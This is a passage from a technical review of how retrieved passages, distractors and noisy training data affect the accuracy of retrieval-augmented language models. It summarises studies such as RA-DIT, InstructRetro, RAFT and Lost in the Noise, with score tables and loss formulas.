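*DRNOISE* (2026) shows that counting lost points can understate the harm to a weak model. The experiment placed one false document in a collection that AI agents searched to solve 100 research tasks. Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped by only 7 points, compared with 66 to 88 points for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two other strong models. However, Qwen had solved only 13% of the tasks before the document was added. On the tasks each model had solved without the document, Qwen gave the false answer 61% of the time once it was added, and the strong models still did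 so more often, between 73% and 98% of the time.

No published test seems to compare how late-2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 perform with a single irrelevant passage and with no passage. The nearest evidence comes from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model with 80 billion parameters. Adding documents that didn't contain the answer lowered the model's scores on factual questions by 30 to 40%. This model is nearly ten times as large as the largest in the HellaSwag experiment, so size alone evidently doesn't stop irrelevant text from doing harm. The prompts also contained four worked examples, which may have limited the drop by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

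### Separating size from training

In most comparisons between large and small models, the models also differ in training. A company's larger model may have been trained on more text, tuned more on instructions, or trained to use search results. Newer models also differ from older ones in all these ways, so if a large 2026 model resists distraction, we can't conclude that size is the reason.

The Pythia results come closest to isolating the effect of size, because all the models were trained on the same text. They support a moderate effect on entrainment. With ten times as many parameters, entrainment by false statements fell by a little under half, while entrainment by random words rose by a little over 40%.

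Training can make a bigger difference than size. In Liu and Chu's experiments, one unrelated sentence did far less damage to instruction-tuned models than to their base versions of the same size. But later training doesn't always protect a model. In *Lost in the Noise*, random documents lowered the average score by 64% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained for step-by-step reasoning.

When AliceAI's developers trained it on questions accompanied by irrelevant text, the loss caused by irrelevant documents shrank from 30–40% to 10%, with no change in the model's size.

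## What training on retrieved passages changes

Fine-tuning a model on questions with retrieved passages in front of them can teach it to handle the passages, and raises its accuracy on open questions. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better use of the passages, because the same training also teaches a base model what kind of answer to give.

### The training step

Each training example has a passage, a question and a reference answer. The model processes all three, but the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, counts only the answer's tokens. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RA-DIT*, write the loss as

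L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(yᵢ | cᵢⱼ ∘ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its answer, and cᵢⱼ is the j-th passage retrieved for that question. The passage affects the answer's probability, but the training objective does not include the probability of the passage itself.

The formula has no term for whether a passage is helpful or misleading. Suppose the training data includes the question about Abraham Lincoln's birth twice, once with a passage that gives the date and once with the passage about Robert Todd. The table uses invented probabilities for the first word of the answer.

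| Passage | Probability of "February" | Probability of "August" | Loss on "February" | Push on the logit of "February" | Push on the logit of "August" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham Lincoln | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.22 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Robert Todd Lincoln | 0.05 | 0.70 | 3.00 | +0.95 | −0.70 |

The last two columns come from the slope of the loss. If the model gives the right token a probability p, training pushes that token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p and pushes each other token's logit down in proportion to its own probability. The misleading passage therefore produces a correction almost five times as large.

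Training over thousands of questions favours a model that uses the passage when it helps and its own knowledge when it doesn't. The loss is high when the model copies from a misleading passage, and also when it ignores the passage on a question it can't answer from its own knowledge.

If neither the passage nor the model's knowledge contains the answer, this loss trains the model to guess. Lin and colleagues partly avoid this by also training on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading exercises in which the correct reply to an unhelpful passage is "I don't know".

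The method has changed little since. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) uses the same kind of loss to train models for a nuclear safety exam. The training passages come from the same search system as the test passages and appear in the same layout.

### GPT fine-tuned with a passage

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of their largest GPT model on open-domain questions. One was trained and tested without passages, and the other with the top Wikipedia passage before every question. The table gives exact-match scores in percent.

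| Fine-tuned GPT | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| One passage | 50.9 | 60.9 |

A passage in front of the question therefore doesn't have to hurt an ordinary GPT model. But only one version had passages in the test, so the 15-point advantage doesn't measure what the model learned about using them. Testing a model with passages after fine-tuning it without them would have separated the value of the passages from the value of training on them.

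Fine-tuning with passages didn't stop the model from copying a wrong answer in the Sanders Associates case. Another of the model's printed errors looks more like a correct answer. Asked where the hotel used in *The Shining* is, the model answered "estes park colorado". Its passage described the film's plot and didn't mention Estes Park, so the model must have relied on what it had learned in training. The reference answer was "The Stanley Hotel", which is in Estes Park, so exact match counted the reply as wrong even though it answers the question as worded.

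### General instruction tuning

Wang and colleagues also instruction-tuned models on 128,000 examples of conversations, instructions and step-by-step reasoning, computing the loss only on the assistant's last response. They then tested the models zero-shot on Natural Questions, with the top retrieved passage in the prompt.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
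| GPT, 8.3B | 24.43 | 29.75 |
| RETRO++, 9.5B | 25.93 | 31.16 |

Instruction tuning raised both models' scores by a little over 5 points, so the small gap between them remained. It helped GPT far less than fine-tuning on the task itself did.

GPT's score of 24.43 before tuning isn't comparable with its 24.1% on HellaSwag. HellaSwag is a four-choice test, so guessing would get about 25%, whereas guessing on open questions would score far below 24.43.

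Wang and colleagues give no zero-shot scores without passages for these models, so their results don't show whether the passage helped or hurt GPT before tuning, or whether tuning changed that. Instruction tuning could have raised scores with and without passages equally, just by teaching the model to give short, direct answers.

### Fine-tuning on HellaSwag

The same researchers did fine-tune their models on HellaSwag, for three passes through the training data. They describe no prepended passages in this experiment.

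| GPT model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 126M | 31.3 | 35.4 |
| 357M | 43.2 | 52.7 |
| 1.3B | 56.7 | 67.7 |
| 8.3B | 72.3 | 75.3 |

Wang and colleagues' explanation for why accuracy collapses when a passage precedes the question implies that fine-tuning would prevent the collapse. The paper doesn't show this, because they apparently never tested the fine-tuned models with a passage.

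Training the 8.3B model on HellaSwag with passages would also have helped identify the cause. If the model had then scored around 75% with passages, training could clearly repair the damage. If it had stayed at 25%, the scoring program would very likely be at fault, because the model would only have had to learn to ignore 64 tokens at the front.

### The two stages of RA-DIT

RA-DIT is a method for adding retrieval to a model after pretraining. Lin and colleagues, at Meta, applied it to three LLaMA base models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. It has two stages:

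1. *Training the language model.* The researchers took 20 datasets of conversations, open questions, reading exercises, summaries and step-by-step reasoning. For most of them, they retrieved three passages per example and turned each into a separate training prompt, with the label "Background:" before the passage and a blank line after it. Reading exercises and summaries mostly kept the text that came with them.
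2. *Training the search system.* The language model measured how probable each retrieved passage made the correct answer. The researchers then adjusted the encoder that turns questions into vectors, so that it ranked the more useful passages higher.

In the first stage, the 65B model performed best after only 300 steps of 128 sequences, each with up to 2,048 tokens. That is at most 79 million tokens, compared with more than a trillion in pretraining.

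In the second stage, the target weight for passage c is

w(c) = e^(p(y | c ∘ x)/τ) / Σ e^(p(y | c′ ∘ x)/τ)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages c′ and τ is 0.01. Such a small τ makes the target very selective. If one passage gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and another gives it 0.25, the first gets e⁵, or about 150, times the weight of the second.

The next table shows the 65B model's scores without passages, with passages but no tuning, and with passages after both stages of tuning. For the last two columns, the system ran the model once for each of ten passages and combined the answers, much as REPLUG does.

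| Test | No passages, untuned | Passages, untuned | Passages, after RA-DIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.2 | 59.7 | 64.6 |
| Natural Questions | 5.2 | 28.8 | 35.2 |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 72.6 | 75.4 |
| HotpotQA | 12.5 | 32.0 | 39.7 |
| Average of ten tests, zero-shot | 22.8 | 43.1 | 50.5 |
| Average of ten tests, five worked examples | 45.0 | 52.7 | 55.2 |

Retrieved passages raised the untuned model's zero-shot average by 20 points, and tuning added another 7. The 8.9% gain reported in the paper's abstract is a relative gain on four of these tests, where the average rose from 45.1 to 49.1.

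Tuning added only 2.5 points when the prompt included five worked examples. Each example came with its own passage, so the prompt already showed the untuned model how passage, question and answer relate.

### Learning to use passages or learning to answer?

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on the same 20 datasets without retrieved passages. Comparing this version with the one tuned on passages gives the best available estimate of the effect of including passages in training. The table shows average zero-shot scores on six tests, all with the original search system.

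| Passages in the test | Untuned | Tuned without retrieved passages | Tuned with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 24.9 | 29.0 |
| 1 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| 3 | 42.8 | 48.1 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 44.3 | 47.8 | 51.0 |

With one passage before each test question, tuning with retrieved passages raised the average by 8.7 points. Ordinary tuning accounted for 7.4 of those points without using any retrieved text, although its data included reading exercises, which gave the model some practice at answering from a passage.

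Training on retrieved passages helped more when the test prompts included more of them. With ten passages instead of three, the model tuned without passages scored slightly lower and the model tuned with them scored higher, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

Tuned models didn't gain more from a passage than the untuned model did. Adding one passage raised average accuracy by 22.4 points for the untuned model and by 18.7 points for the model tuned on passages. Tuning improved accuracy more without a passage than with one.

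With five worked examples and one passage, the untuned model scored 54.3, slightly above the tuned models' 53.2 and 53.7. This suggests the untuned model could already read passages well and mainly needed examples of the task.

In *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 32% of 500 multi-step questions correctly with seven retrieved passages, and 44% after fine-tuning. Answers without the required marker counted as wrong, so some of the gain may come from learning to follow the format rather than learning to use the passages.

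### How tuning changes individual answers

The averages don't show how training on retrieved passages changes the model's confidence in answers based on misleading passages. One HotpotQA question asks for the June 2016 population of a coastal town at the end of Australia's Oxley Highway, which was 45,698. The table shows the two tuned models' answers with each of the top three passages, and the probability each model assigned to its answer.

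| Retrieved passage | Tuned without retrieved passages | Tuned with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic on a motorway elsewhere | "I don't know" (54%) | "10,000" (0.07%) |
| A post office for sale in the town | "45,698" (68%) | "45,698" (84%) |
| A camping guide to the area | "76,000" (39%) | "76,000" (0.8%) |

Both models copied the wrong number from the camping guide, but the one tuned on passages gave that answer a probability of under 1%. When the system combined the answers from all ten passages, that model got the question right and the other replied "I don't know".

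The example also shows a drawback of tuning on passages, because the tuned model made up a number when given the motorway passage, which contains no answer. The number did no harm here because it had a low probability and the system weighed it against other answers. If the system had used only one passage, as in the HellaSwag experiment, and it had been this one, the user would have received the invented number instead of "I don't know".

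In another example, the models were asked when the band that made the guitarist Charlotte Hatherley famous was formed. The top passage didn't give that year, but mentioned that Hatherley first played with the band in 1997. The model tuned without retrieved passages answered "1997", while the one tuned with them gave the correct year, 1992, which must have come from its training. Lin and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their method, so the examples don't show how often such corrections happen.

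RA-DIT also tested the tuned 65B model on HellaSwag without passages, to check that the training hadn't damaged what the model already knew. The model scored 85.1%. RA-DIT therefore doesn't show whether its training protects a model on HellaSwag when a passage comes first.

### InstructRetro with its encoder removed

*InstructRetro* adds retrieval during pretraining and then applies instruction tuning. The researchers started with a 43-billion-parameter GPT model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They added RETRO's encoder and cross-attention and continued pretraining on another 100 billion tokens, feeding retrieved passages through the encoder. Training the resulting 48-billion-parameter model took 2.58% more computing time than training the plain GPT on the same total amount of text.

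The researchers switched off the encoder during instruction tuning because they had no good passages for that data and expected search results from the pretraining corpus to be noisy. Instruction tuning therefore changed only the decoder.

The researchers tested all the models with passages or other reference text in their prompts. They ran the new model with the encoder on and off, and compared it with a plain GPT that had the same instruction tuning.

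| Zero-shot exact match | Plain GPT, 43B | New model, encoder off | New model, encoder on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |

The decoder kept its advantage over the plain GPT without the encoder, even though the two models now had the same design and received passages in the same way. Whatever the decoder had gained from pretraining with retrieval must have been in its own weights.

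The researchers think this pretraining improved the decoder's ability to use information in its prompt. The results fit that explanation, but the decoder might also have become a better language model in general. The main tests can't distinguish between these two effects because they always supplied reference text.

RETRO's scores on HellaSwag could reflect either its separate encoder or its training. *InstructRetro* gives some reason to think that the training alone can change how a decoder handles text in its prompt. But the gain on Natural Questions was only 1.9 points, and the plain GPT also did well with passages, so after instruction tuning, a model of this size didn't need pretraining with retrieval to use a passage.

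### Does training reduce attention to the passage?

In the most direct measurement, training increased the model's attention to relevant passages. This is the opposite of what we might expect if the model fails because it attends too much to the passage.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. One version of the training placed eight documents on the subject before each question, and another used only the questions and answers.

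They then gave both versions documents that supported the correct answer. For each attention head, they added up the attention weights on the documents while the model wrote its answer, then took the highest total in each layer. The version trained with documents attended significantly more to them in all four subjects, mostly in the middle layers.

Two other studies found similar shifts on different tasks. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made several models attend more to evidence in intermediate layers when they had to revise a judgement. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to score a document's relevance to a query. After training, attention between document and query rose in layers 8 to 22, while attention to exact word matches generally fell from layer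 11 on, except in the last layer. Attending less to exact matches could help with hard distractors, which share many words with the question, but the study didn't test question answering.

To test whether the rise in attention changed the answers, Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the training on the smaller models, updating only some of the weights. Training only the attention components improved accuracy with supporting documents but made the models more vulnerable to documents that supported a wrong answer. Training only the MLPs improved accuracy without documents and reduced the damage from misleading ones. Training on documents thus makes a model rely more on its prompt, at least in part through attention.

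Models trained with relevant documents came to rely on them, and did worse than models trained with irrelevant documents when the test had no documents or misleading ones. The researchers' explanation is that training stores fewer facts in a model's weights when the prompt already contains them.

Irrelevant documents did very little harm, however. When the researchers put eight documents from another subject before each question, the models trained with relevant documents scored within 0.5 points of their accuracy without any documents. Paying more attention to useful text evidently didn't make these models easy to distract with irrelevant text. But documents on another subject are easier to recognise as useless than the related but unhelpful passages a search system returns. The paper also doesn't report the same test for the models before fine-tuning.

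The attention measurements also covered only supporting documents. Training could teach a model to attend more to helpful passages and less to useless ones, as Wang and colleagues' conjecture requires, but no published study seems to have measured a base model's attention to an irrelevant retrieved passage before and after such training.

### Can fine-tuning teach a model to ignore noise?

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* that ordinary fine-tuning is badly suited to teaching a model to ignore irrelevant text. In their ideal case, an attention head gives irrelevant tokens no attention and divides its attention among the relevant tokens as if the irrelevant ones weren't there.

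Fine-tuning adds an amount to each token's attention score. To preserve the balance between relevant tokens, it must add nearly the same amount to all of them. If each weight has to stay within 10% of its ideal value, the amounts added to any two relevant tokens can differ by at most ln(1.1/0.9), or about 0.2. Fine-tuning must also push every irrelevant token's score far down. Doing both is hard because the added amount is a simple function of the tokens' internal states. One proposed remedy is to pass the amount through a curve that exaggerates small differences around zero and flattens out above zero.

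The argument shows that one head will have difficulty reaching this ideal. Fine-tuned models could still answer well, since a model can answer correctly without preserving its original attention pattern and can divide the work among many heads. The researchers accept that one head could filter while another reads, but they doubt that fine-tuning changes a model enough to produce this division.

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) argue in *FocuSFT* that ordinary fine-tuning causes a different problem by leaving the model with too little attention on the text in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 transcripts of AI agents at work. In one 4,096-token transcript, the first five tokens received 30.1% of the attention from the response, averaged over all layers, while the instructions and tool results together received 13.5%.

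Their own method raised that share to 41.4%. It makes temporary changes to the MLPs that help the model fit each example, then trains the main weights with those changes in place. It also lets prompt tokens attend to one another in both directions during training. Accuracy at finding and combining facts in long stories was 9.6 to 14.2 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, which hardly improved on the original model.

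These figures, which compare two training methods on a single transcript, show that two models trained on the same data can attend very differently to their prompts. The effect of "training with passages" therefore depends on the method too. Pei and colleagues don't report the original model's attention in this comparison, so the figures don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning raised or lowered it.

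### Training models to search

Since 2025, many researchers have trained models to run searches themselves. Given a question, the model reasons in writing and issues a search query. A program inserts the results, and the model continues until it gives a final answer. Reinforcement learning then makes runs that end in a correct answer more likely. As in the earlier method, training rewards the model for using helpful results and for not being misled by bad ones.

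The loss covers the model's own reasoning and queries as well as its final answer, but excludes the retrieved text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says the loss should count only tokens the model chose, because otherwise training reinforces text that came from the search system.

*R1-Searcher* (2025) puts markers around the retrieved documents and leaves everything between them out of the loss. *Search-R1* (2025) compared training with and without retrieved text in the loss on Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that training was more stable and the results better when it was excluded. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 36.1 on seven sets of questions with retrieved text excluded from the loss and 34.5 with it included.

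These models receive retrieved text under different conditions from the GPT models on HellaSwag. The question comes first, the model's own output triggers the retrieval, and markers can show where the retrieved text begins and ends. Training under these conditions may not carry over fully to a passage placed before the question with no request or markers.

### Which models still lack this training

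The GPT models in the HellaSwag experiment and the LLaMA base models of 2023 were not trained with retrieval. This is less true of newer models, and even a base model may now have had similar training. AliceAI's developers, for example, trained their base model on questions accompanied by irrelevant text.

Instruction-tuned models are harder to classify as trained or untrained to use retrieved passages. Many were never trained on search results, but their data often includes reading exercises, which also put a passage before a question. In Lin and colleagues' tests, tuning on this kind of data produced most of the zero-shot gain that tuning on retrieved passages did. A model tuned this way has therefore had much of the relevant training, even if it strictly counts as untrained.

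Developers rarely publish details of how they train web-searching assistants on search results, so outsiders can't tell how many of the results were irrelevant or where they appeared in the prompt.

The description still applies most clearly when someone connects a search system to a base model, or to one fine-tuned only on questions and answers, which is easy to do with open models.

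## How much noise to put in the training data

A model fine-tuned only on passages that contain the answer doesn't learn how to handle passages that don't. After this tuning, a useless passage can lower its accuracy more than it would have before. Mixing useless passages into the training data prevents much of this loss, usually without making the model much worse at using good ones. Studies disagree about how many to add and what kind.

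### Why clean data teaches a model to trust every passage

Training favours whichever habit makes the right answers most probable on the training examples. A model could copy from every passage, or it could check whether the passage answers the question and fall back on its own knowledge if not. Suppose copying gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 when the passage is useful and 0.01 when it is useless, while checking gives 0.85 and 0.30. With these invented figures, the average losses are:

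| Useless passages in training | Loss from copying | Loss from checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 2.36 | 0.68 |

When every training passage is useful, always copying from the passage gives a lower loss than first checking whether it is useful, because checking sometimes rejects a good passage. Checking gives the lower loss once about 2% of the passages are useless. Real training probably needs more than 2%, since the model also needs enough examples of useless passages to learn to recognise them.

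Much of the early evidence comes from three studies from 2023 and 2024, which used models that are now several generations old. Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of training on clean data in *Assessing “Implicit” Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on about 3,000 questions from each of five datasets. The passage was useful in 100%, 80% or 50% of the training examples. For the rest, the researchers used the least helpful of the top ten search results.

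The table shows the five models' average scores when tested with an unhelpful passage. The score is recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The last column is for models trained and tested without passages.

| Questions | Untuned | 0% useless in training | 20% useless | 50% useless | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 36.0 | 15.2 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 45.6 |
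| Science | 43.2 | 30.5 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 59.3 |
| Amazon products | 43.7 | 42.2 | 49.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| Conversations | 23.1 | 22.8 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 45.0 |
| Multi-step questions | 8.9 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 19.0 |

Training with only useful passages cut the general knowledge score by more than half. With 20% useless passages, the score rose above the untuned model's, and 50% raised it slightly further. When the test passage was useful, the average score across all five datasets was 70.7 after training with no useless passages, 71.7 with 20% and 70.7 with 50%. The noise did not visibly lower these averages, though each test had only 200 questions.

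The researchers updated all the weights in these models. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the damage from training on clean data varied widely between models. On general knowledge questions with an unhelpful passage, Llama 2 7B fell to 8.4, while Vicuna-33B stayed at 53.3, its score before tuning.

Shen and colleagues also tested two closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only by prompting them, so we can't tell how training on noise would have affected them. With prompting alone, the closed models were no better than untuned Vicuna-33B at ignoring unhelpful passages. Such a passage lowered GPT-4's score on general knowledge from 71.1 to 52.5 and Vicuna's from 57.6 to 53.3, even though the prompt told both models to use their own knowledge if the passage didn't help.

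### A thousand questions with mixed passages

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) call a model robust if relevant passages improve its answers and irrelevant ones don't make them worse.

Researchers trained Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with one of three search results, chosen with equal probability: the top Google result, a low-ranked result (about ninth), or the top result for another question. They trained separate versions on multi-step questions, one on about 500 from 2WikiMQA and one on 400 from StrategyQA, which asks things like whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a black rhinoceros. Each version took less than four hours to train on one graphics processor.

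| Test | Passage in the test | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 34.1 | – | – |
| Natural Questions | Top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Natural Questions | Random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | None | 42.2 | – | – |
| 2WikiMQA | Top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 2WikiMQA | Random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
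| StrategyQA | None | 69.8 | – | – |
| StrategyQA | Top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA | Random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

With a random passage, the model trained on the mixture came within 0.6 points of the score without passages on all three tests, so it met the second condition. It clearly met the first condition on two of the tests, but on StrategyQA even the top search result hardly helped.

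In the 2024 study, training on only the top search results did much less harm than training on clean data. Top results sometimes lack the answer, so this data probably already contained some noise.

Worked examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Yoran and colleagues gave the untuned model six worked examples, then a random passage and a new question. The model got 28.2% of Natural Questions right when the examples had no passages, but only 17.2% when each example came with a top search result.

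### Filtering out passages instead

The same researchers also tried leaving the model unchanged and discarding unhelpful passages. They used an entailment model, a network trained to judge whether one text follows from another:

1. The language model answers once with the passage and once without it.
2. The entailment model reads the passage, followed by the question and the answer the passage led to.
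3. If it gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the passage supports this answer, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise it uses the one produced without the passage.

On multi-step questions, the passages must support every intermediate answer too. The table shows results for untuned Llama-2-13B, with worked examples that mixed top-ranked and low-ranked passages.

| Test | No passage | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random | Random, filtered |
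|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |

The filter removed nearly all the harm from random passages, but on 2WikiMQA it also removed two thirds of the benefit from top results. The entailment model put the probability of entailment below one third in 83% of cases on that dataset, even though using the passages in those cases raised the score by 12 points.

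Yoran and colleagues then read 25 cases per dataset in which the filter had rejected a passage that led to a correct answer. In about half, the passage did support the answer and the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the answer was right but didn't follow from the passage alone, perhaps because the language model had combined the passage with information from its training. The filter therefore discards some passages that help the model without proving the answer.

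### Leaving out the useful passage

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about a fixed collection of documents. The usual training prompt contains one useful document and four distractors, but some prompts contain only distractors. The best share of distractor-only prompts was 60%, 40% or zero, depending on the dataset, and *RAFT* suggests 20% as a general setting.

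The test always included the useful document, so these figures don't measure how well the model copes when the search fails to find it. Part of the reason for leaving that document out of training examples was to make the model memorise answers. Memorising makes sense when later questions are about the same documents, but it should help less with a new collection.

The best number of distractors to put beside the useful document in training prompts varied by dataset. In tests with the top three search results, it was three for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA. Training on the useful document alone often gave worse results.

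*RAFT* also shows documents lowering the accuracy of a model fine-tuned without them. After training on requests for code that uses TensorFlow Hub, a library of machine learning models, the model got 86.6% of requests right without documents and 60.3% with them. RAFT training raised the score with documents to 86.9%, only 0.3 points above the first model's score without them.

On a similar test for Hugging Face's library, adding documents lowered the score from 61.1% to 42.6%, and RAFT training raised it to 74.0%. However, the RAFT training answers included step-by-step reasoning that quoted the documents. Without that reasoning, RAFT scored 59.1%, which is below the 61.1% scored with no documents, so the gain over using no documents came from the reasoning, not from the choice of passages.

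### Training on the most distracting passages

In 2025, Amiraz and colleagues chose training data using their measure of how distracting a passage is. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. In the "hard" training set, half of the questions had one useful passage and the four most distracting ones, and the other half had the five most distracting ones. Two comparison sets used the top five search results, one with re-sorting by a second model and one without.

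The table shows accuracy on other questions from Natural Questions, split by whether the prompt contained a useful passage.

| Training passages | 3B, none useful | 3B, one useful | 8B, none useful | 8B, one useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15.2 | 51.4 | 12.8 | 56.7 |
| Top five | 13.3 | 57.1 | 21.0 | 62.4 |
| Top five, re-sorted | 11.5 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 63.2 |
| Hard | 21.4 | 55.6 | 32.0 | 59.8 |

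Training on ordinary search results taught the 3B model to use good passages but made it slightly worse when no passage was useful. Training on hard passages improved its performance in both cases. Over all prompts, training on hard passages beat training on ordinary ones by up to about 7.5 points, with the largest gain for the 3B model on WebQuestions, a dataset it hadn't trained on.

The 8B model's gain came with weaker use of good passages. When the prompt had a useful passage, the model's accuracy was 3.4 points lower on Natural Questions and 3.9 points lower on PopQA than after training on re-sorted results. It lost almost no accuracy on the other two datasets.

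A third of the test prompts contained distractors chosen in the same way as those in the hard training set, which gives that set an advantage. But training on it also produced large gains on prompts where ordinary search results included nothing useful, so the model had learned more than how to recognise one kind of distractor.

The hard set also had more prompts without a useful passage. The published scores imply that about 37% of the Natural Questions test prompts lacked one. If half of the hard test prompts lacked one, as in training, then so did about 31% of the ordinary ones. Raising the share of such prompts from 20% to 50% made a fairly small difference in Shen and colleagues' tests, so the harder passages probably account for most of the gain here. No experiment changed the difficulty of the passages while keeping that share fixed.

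### Does the mixture matter for stronger models?

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Robust RAG* that carefully selecting training passages matters less as models improve. They trained two chat models with different kinds of passage and tested them with the top five search results. The table gives average exact match across four question sets.

| Training passage | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
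|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with worked examples | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| One with the answer, where available | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Top search result | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| Random choice from the search results | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Mixture from Yoran and colleagues | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| Result for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 |

Training on passages unrelated to the question raised Llama 2's score from 2.2 to 39.8, about as much as training on passages that contained the answer. Most of the gain must have come from learning to give short answers, which fits what Lin and colleagues found with RA-DIT.

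The gap between the best and worst choice of passage is 2.3 points for Llama 2 and 3.3 for Llama 3, so these averages don't support the claim that the choice matters less for the stronger model. However, a loss function that penalises uneven performance across kinds of passage did lose its advantage with Llama 3. It raised Llama 2 to 46.7, well above every row in the table, but Llama 3 scored only 46.9 with it.

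Ding and colleagues also found that models of up to 3 billion parameters did best on HotpotQA after training on passages with the answer, while larger ones did better with random search results. The large gains that Amiraz and colleagues got from hard distractors in a 3B model don't necessarily contradict this, because those gains were largest on prompts with no useful passage, while the HotpotQA scores average over all prompts. A small model that gets better at rejecting bad passages and slightly worse at using good ones can improve on prompts with no useful passage and still score lower on HotpotQA.

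Different kinds of noise also cause different errors. Yoran and colleagues examined answers to Natural Questions that irrelevant passages had made wrong. The wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases with low-ranked search results, but in only 37% with random passages. Training that protects against one kind of noise may not protect against the other. On 2WikiMQA, compared with training without passages, training on top results raised the score with low-ranked passages from 40.8 to 43.9 but lowered the score with random passages from 40.4 to 37.5.

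More recent recipes often combine several kinds of noise. *OpenDecoder* (2026) replaces half of the retrieved passages with lower-ranked and unrelated ones, and can shuffle the result so that the model can't infer relevance from position. Liu and colleagues' work on noise filtering shuffles useful passages together with three useless ones from a vector search. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025), which trains a model to summarise passages, treats factual errors as more damaging than irrelevance and inserts such errors into some of the useful passages.

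If a system must handle failed searches, these results support leaving the useful passage out of 20 to 50% of the training examples and replacing it with related but unhelpful passages that the system itself retrieved. Adding a few random passages as well takes little extra effort.

### Reasoning models and the failure of supervised tuning

*Lost in the Noise*, from January 2026, reports much worse results for supervised fine-tuning on noisy data. Its benchmark combines 11 existing tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. It evaluates seven reasoning models on clean prompts and on prompts with random documents, an unrelated chat or hard distractors.

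Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9% with random documents and by 38% with hard distractors. Hard distractors cut its score from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that draw on several news articles, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

The largest reported loss, 80.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, overstates the typical damage. It is based on the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero can drag down, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. With random documents, the model's loss is 64% by the harmonic mean but 25% by the ordinary average.

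The researchers then compared remedies on three of the models. They built a training dataset from mathematics, programming, science and conversation problems, adding distractors to some and helpful hints to others. The table gives ordinary averages of the 11 published scores with hard distractors.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
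| Prompting | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, final answer only | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer and source | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

In the last row, the model also earned a reward for picking out the helpful information in the prompt while reasoning. This reduced the share of reasoning that followed a distractor. When only the final answer is rewarded, a model gets the same reward for using the right source as for ignoring the prompt and remembering the answer.

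Three context engineering methods, which repeatedly rewrite the prompt or keep notes for later questions, brought little improvement and sometimes removed information the model needed.

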